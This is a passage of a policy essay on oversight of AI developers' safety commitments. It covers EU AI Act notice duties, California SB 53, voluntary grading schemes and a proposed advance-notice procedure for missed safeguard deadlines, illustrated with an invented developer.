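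The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a panel of reviewers give letter grades. Reviewers can judge whether to believe a document, which isn't possible with a checklist, but the grades also depend on who the reviewers are.

The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct with eleven commitments for AI developers. Companies can answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers without grading them. This helps readers compare companies' accounts, but each company decides how much to admit.

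| Exercise | Main evidence | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments study | Companies' own documents | Average of about 53% | Whether the documents are true, or whether conduct changed |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Companies' disclosures | Average of about 40 out of 100 | Whether an open company is a safe one |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Reviewers' judgement | Best grade C+ | How a different panel would grade |
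| Hiroshima Process reports | Companies' answers to a questionnaire | No grade | What a company chose to leave out |

Low scores on these exercises are more reliable than high ones, because a high score mostly shows that the company is good at producing documents. If a company promised to do something and has published nothing about it after more than a year, that is informative even if the explanation turns out to be innocent.

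### Using the record against its author

Formal reports can be useful even when they are insincere, because once an organisation has put a claim in writing, other people can hold it to that claim. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises". They point to Daniel Thomas's research on the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which Europe's communist governments accepted human rights language they had no intention of honouring. Activists then used the text against those governments.

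Google faced a similar case in 2012. It had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would keep its advertising cookies from tracking them, but Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, found that Google was getting around those settings. That August, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission relied on Google's own statements, including its claim to follow an advertising association's voluntary code. Google did not admit liability, and the sum was trivial for a company of its size, but the case shows that a voluntary statement can have legal consequences.

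The Google case also shows that several other conditions have to be met. Google's claim was specific, and an outsider could test it with an ordinary browser. An agency also had the power to act, but it could seek a fine only because Google had signed a settlement the year before, over a different product, promising not to misrepresent its privacy practices.

AI safety claims rarely meet all of these conditions. xAI's threshold for lying was specific enough to support a precise accusation about its coding model, but no authority pursued the accusation. Most other claims concern tests and security measures inside a company, where no outsider can do what Mayer did.

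The record can also disappear or change. Anthropic publishes its old policies with the new ones, so readers can see what it dropped, whereas xAI edited its Grok 4 safety report without announcing the change. Outsiders who want to rely on a company's statements later should keep their own dated copies.

Holding companies to their words also encourages vagueness, because lawyers learn from cases like Google's that the safest response to breaking a specific promise is to make vaguer ones. A fair grader would therefore mark down a vague promise at least as heavily as a specific one that a company openly reported missing.

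## Adding an advance-notice procedure to AI commitments

The EU AI Act already requires a form of advance notice from AI developers. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 52* of the Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

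A developer can know early that a duty will apply to it. The Paul, Weiss law firm memo *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* (2025) explains that the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and to report any change once training ends. But a developer that expects to fail to meet the duty needs a different procedure for saying so, and the EU has only parts of one.

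### What a late developer can do under EU rules

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) wrote that developers who expected difficulties should "proactively inform" its AI Office, which supervises them, how and when they would comply. This is nearly an advance-notice clause, but the guidelines are not binding, the passage covered only models that companies had trained or planned by 2 August, and the Commission did not promise a decision in response.

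A late developer risked little in the first year. Its duties already applied, but the European Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* also promised that companies that had signed its code of practice would be treated as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment at once. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can still write to the AI Office about a failure it expects, but it cannot know what it would get in return.

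Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. Under the code, a company must review its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to believe that its adherence to it "has been or will be materially undermined". The review must list any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. If the review reveals a risk of future failures, the company must write a remediation plan.

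The code therefore requires companies to look for anticipated non-compliance, but does not clearly require them to report it. A company must give the AI Office its framework and any update within five business days, but this duty does not mention the review or the remediation plan. A company could conclude in June that it will lack a safeguard in September, write a good remediation plan and not send it to the AI Office. The AI Office has the power to ask for the plan, but would first have to suspect that it existed.

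The code does contain one individual extension. A company must give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model. It can send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately supplies an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Like the extensions in the disarmament treaties, this one is capped and conditional, but it is much shorter. However, it delays only the full report and not the release, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees that report.

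Each company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. This forecast is useful because outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether a safeguard tied to a model's capabilities is running late.

The Commission can also turn a company's plan into a legal obligation. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can require safeguards or withdraw a model from the market. Before it does either, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to the commitments companies can offer under EU competition law. Making a late developer's dates binding would give them more force than Russia's dates for destroying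 its chemical weapons ever had. But the AI Office opens the dialogue, and a company may not want to invite one that could end in a recall.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

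Under the law, a developer in California that expects to miss its own security deadline is safer removing the deadline than reporting that it will be late. It can remove the deadline first and explain afterwards, as long as its new framework still covers the subjects the law lists. If it keeps the deadline and admits that it will be late, it gives the state's attorney general evidence of a coming violation.

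SB 53 lets developers change one deadline by giving notice. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law, but it requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It has no procedure for a developer that expects it will not meet a duty.

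| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office, in full | The public, with redactions |
| Notice of a change | Within five business days, with a log of reasons | Within 30 days, with a justification |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, unless an exception applies | None required, but developers must describe any they use |
| Notice that a duty will be missed | Invited in 2025 for the start of the rules, with no set response | No procedure |
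| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The European and Californian penalties differ enormously for a large company. A company with $20 billion in yearly turnover would face a European maximum of $600 million. California's fine would matter little to a developer that saves $5 million by postponing a security project, so an advance-notice procedure there would depend more on reputation.

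### More time for everyone

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave every company more time to meet a different set of duties. These apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or banks use to judge borrowers. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

| Duty | Original date | New date | Extra time |
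|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

Regulators were responsible for much of the delay. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that their systems complied, but the text published by the Council of the EU cites the standards' "delayed preparation". The law firm Pinsent Masons likewise describes the extra time as a chance for policymakers to produce standards, tools and guidelines.

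A general extension was a sensible response to this problem. If each company had requested its own extension, the AI Office would have received many letters giving the same reason and learned nothing from them. Penalising a company for failing to follow unfinished standards would also have been unfair.

The drawback is that a company that was nearly ready got the same 16 months as one that had not started, and neither had to say what it had done or when it would finish. Companies that had spent money to meet the August 2026 deadline may also conclude that they would do better to wait next time, especially as the change became law so close to that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that legislators split these changes from a larger package and fast-tracked them so they would take effect in time.

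The Commission originally proposed something closer to a conditional extension. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that a transition period would have begun once the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. This would have tied the extra time to the late standards, but companies could not have planned around a date that depended on a standards committee. The final law sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but may be too early if the standards are late again.

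According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), the Omnibus did not defer the duties that already applied to general-purpose models, so it did not help the developers of the most advanced models. If one of these developers is late because of its own supplier or budget, it needs an individual procedure, since there is no reason to move its competitors' deadline as well.

Individual notices could also show when a general extension is justified. If one developer reports that it cannot find a qualified outside evaluator, it may have started looking too late, but if six report this in the same quarter, the regulator should probably extend the deadline for all of them. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 guidelines that the supply of evaluators was still developing, but had no notices from which to judge how serious the shortage was.

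### A draft procedure

The draft below is for safety commitments with deadlines, whether a law imposes them or a company makes them voluntarily. The time limits are proposals, though several come from the EU code.

| Step | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The team responsible for a safeguard thinks it more likely than not that the developer will miss the due date, or that a model will need the safeguard before it is ready. |
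| Notice period | The developer gives notice within five business days, however near the deadline. The examiner also asks it 90 and 30 days before each due date whether it is on schedule. |
| Contents | The duty and the version of the framework that contains it; what will be missing; the cause and when the developer learned of it; its best estimate of when it will finish; dated milestones; the models affected; the proposed interim safeguards. |
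| Examiner | The regulator or, for a voluntary commitment, an outside body that the developer names in advance and cannot dismiss during a case. |
| Decision | Within 15 business days the examiner accepts the plan, shortens it, adds conditions or refuses it. If it does not answer, there is no extension, but the developer pays no fine for the days it spends waiting. |
| Interim safeguards | From the original due date, the developer uses substitute protections and does not release the affected models more widely or make them more capable. |
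| Public part | Within five business days of the decision, the examiner publishes the duty, the old and new dates, the general cause and its reasons. |
| Confidential part | Only the examiner sees technical details that would help an attacker. |
| Expiry | An extension lasts at most 90 days. The developer can renew it once, for at most 45 days, and only for a new cause. After that it is in breach. |
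| Silence | On the due date an executive signs a statement that the safeguard works or that names what is missing. Failing to give notice is a separate violation with a heavier penalty than the delay. |

The trigger refers to the responsible team because executives could otherwise delay notice by avoiding bad news. The threshold is "more likely than not" so that developers don't have to report every small risk. A developer should also be able to send a one-paragraph warning when the odds are lower, without having to answer the full set of questions.

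The questions at 90 and 30 days are modeled on the letters that the mine ban committee sends to states each January. Asking them takes very little effort, and the answers provide a statement that someone can later check, where otherwise there would be silence.

Outsiders can't see whether a company has finished protecting its servers, and if the company says nothing, they may never find out. Treaty bodies rarely have this problem, since everyone can see on the due date that a state still has minefields. The signed statement helps because, although outsiders still can't see whether the work is done, an executive who knowingly signs a false statement takes a personal risk, and California already bans false statements about compliance.

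The restriction on release is included because an AI developer can nearly always postpone a launch, while most states that miss a deadline have no similar option. Angola's minefields, for example, already exist. A company that promised a safeguard before releasing a model can delay the release, so it does not need an extension. Extensions make sense mainly for models already in use and for duties with a fixed calendar date.

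A developer that gives timely notice and keeps to the accepted plan should pay no fine for the delay. Each decision should state that the original duty continues and that the examiner can act if the developer misses the new date. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention left out such a statement in 2011.

The European Commission could probably run most of this under its existing powers, by inviting notices again and using Article 93 to make the plans binding. It would need a way to receive the notices. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list the documents that developers submit through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform. The list includes reports of serious incidents and requests to reconsider a model's classification, but not notices of an expected failure.

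California might not need a new law either. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a developer that wrote this procedure into its framework would probably be legally bound by it. The developer could still remove the procedure later, which is one reason a law requiring it would be better.

### An invented example

Fernhill, an invented AI developer, has promised in version 4 of its framework that by 15 September no single employee will be able to copy the weights of its most capable models. This requires special hardware at all five of its data centres. On 8 June its supplier says the hardware for two of the centres will not arrive until 20 October.

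| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 June | The security team concludes that Fernhill will miss the date. |
| 15 June | Fernhill gives notice and asks for an extension to 15 December. |
| 6 July | The examiner grants an extension to 15 November for the two sites. |
| 13 July | The examiner publishes a summary. |
| 15 September | An executive signs a statement that three sites are ready and two are not. Interim limits begin. |
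| 20 October | The hardware arrives. |
| 9 November | Fernhill finishes both sites, and the examiner's staff check them. |

Fernhill asked for 91 extra days. The examiner asked how long installation had taken at the other sites and learned it was 18 days at each. Fernhill could install the hardware at both remaining sites at once, so work that began on 20 October should end on 7 November. The examiner added eight days for problems and refused the last month.

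From 15 September until the work is done, two employees must approve any access to weights at the unfinished sites, and a cap on outgoing data makes copying a model slow. Fernhill can keep running its existing models there, but it can run the new model it planned to release in October only at the three finished sites, so it launches to fewer customers than it wanted.

That burden gives companies a reason not to request an extension they don't need. It falls mainly on companies that want to launch during the delay, and it ends as soon as the safeguard works, so Fernhill has a reason to finish the installation quickly. A fine would not have given Fernhill that reason, because it would have been the same whether the work was finished in November or December.

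The public summary states that protection against insider theft is late at some sites because of a supplier, and that Fernhill has until 15 November. Customers and other developers can learn about the delay from the summary, but it doesn't identify the sites or the hardware, so it would be little help to a thief.

Without the procedure, Fernhill could have issued version 4.1 in August and promised the protection at "most" sites. It would then have had 30 days under California's law to publish the change and its reasons. Nobody would have asked about the 18 days, and the new model could have run at all five sites.

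This case is easy because the cause is clear and someone can count the days. Suppose Fernhill had instead promised a reliable test of whether a model is deceiving its evaluators. Nobody knows how long the research will take, so a 90-day extension would mean little. The examiner would do better to refuse a new date, keep the limits on release, and ask for a report on the research every three months. The mine ban parties do something similar when they give a state time to survey its land before asking for a full clearance plan.

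### Objections to borrowing from treaties

Treaty bodies decide slowly compared with the pace of AI development. The mine ban parties took eight months to decide on Angola's request, and a developer might release two models in that time. A standing examiner can decide much faster than a yearly meeting, and the EU code already sets limits of five and 15 business days for other documents. A faster review would be less thorough, however. In three weeks an examiner can check a delivery date and an installation record, but probably not a company's whole security programme, so each notice should cover only one duty.

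Examining notices quickly also requires staff. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the code's drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would owe the systemic-risk duties. If 15 developers each sent four notices a year, and each notice took ten working days to examine, three full-time staff could handle them all. But the experts also warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission changed it. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and said its few staff were always meeting urgent deadlines.

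A harder objection is that candour helps rivals. Fernhill's competitors can tell its customers in July that its security is late, while saying nothing about their own. The signed statements reduce this advantage, because every developer under the same rule has to confirm its position on the due date. The examiner could also publish all the statements together, so an honest admission appears beside other companies' claims. Neither measure helps against a competitor in a country without such a rule.

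*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) addresses that gap through trade. It proposes an international body that would certify whether each country enforces agreed AI standards on the companies in its territory. Countries would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries specialised chips. These restrictions resemble the trade suspensions for endangered species, which a state cannot escape by leaving the treaty. The system would take years to negotiate, and the largest AI powers would have to accept an outside judgment of their own regulators.

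Notices could also expose security weaknesses. Splitting the notice into public and confidential parts helps, but attackers could still learn when to try from a bare statement that a protection is late. The examiner should be able to hold back the public part until the developer has fixed the weakness, but for no more than 90 days. Without that limit, companies would describe embarrassing delays as security matters. Spies would also target the examiner's files, so the most sensitive details should stay at the company, where the examiner's staff can read them.

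Many companies will worry that a notice would be used as a confession in a later lawsuit or investigation. The EU code addresses this worry for serious incidents by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A notice of delay should have the same protection, but only for the delay itself. It shouldn't protect a company that uses a notice about one safeguard to help hide the failure of another.

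The most damaging difference between AI commitments and treaties is that companies can rewrite their own commitments, as Anthropic did eight days before a launch. An advance-notice procedure is useless if a developer can remove the duty the day before notice is due.

A waiting period would solve much of this. Any change that weakens a dated commitment would take effect 90 days after the developer publishes it, and would not apply to a duty that falls due within those 90 days. California could achieve this with a short amendment, since its 30-day period now runs after the change. Developers would object that they sometimes need to correct a mistake quickly, which is fair, so the examiner should be able to approve an urgent change sooner. Changes that strengthen a commitment should take effect at once. (Developers and examiners will argue about which changes are which. Replacing one security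 measure with another can be both.)

A waiting period may also make companies more reluctant to promise anything specific. Only legal minimums can really solve this problem. A regulator can require every framework to contain dated commitments on certain subjects, but companies can leave them out under a voluntary scheme.

Finally, AI companies have no body of peers like the committees of states that examine treaty requests. This is probably less of a loss than it seems, because competing developers could not safely show each other their security plans, and agreeing among themselves to postpone safeguards might break competition law. Peers can also be lenient when they expect to need an extension themselves, as the mine ban committee shows.

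A regulator avoids those problems but is less likely to hear about trouble informally, as diplomats and aid agencies often do. The experts who drafted the EU code suggested a partial remedy, a dedicated AI Office channel for whistleblowers. It would matter most for companies that give no notice, because their engineers may be the only people who know that a safeguard is late.
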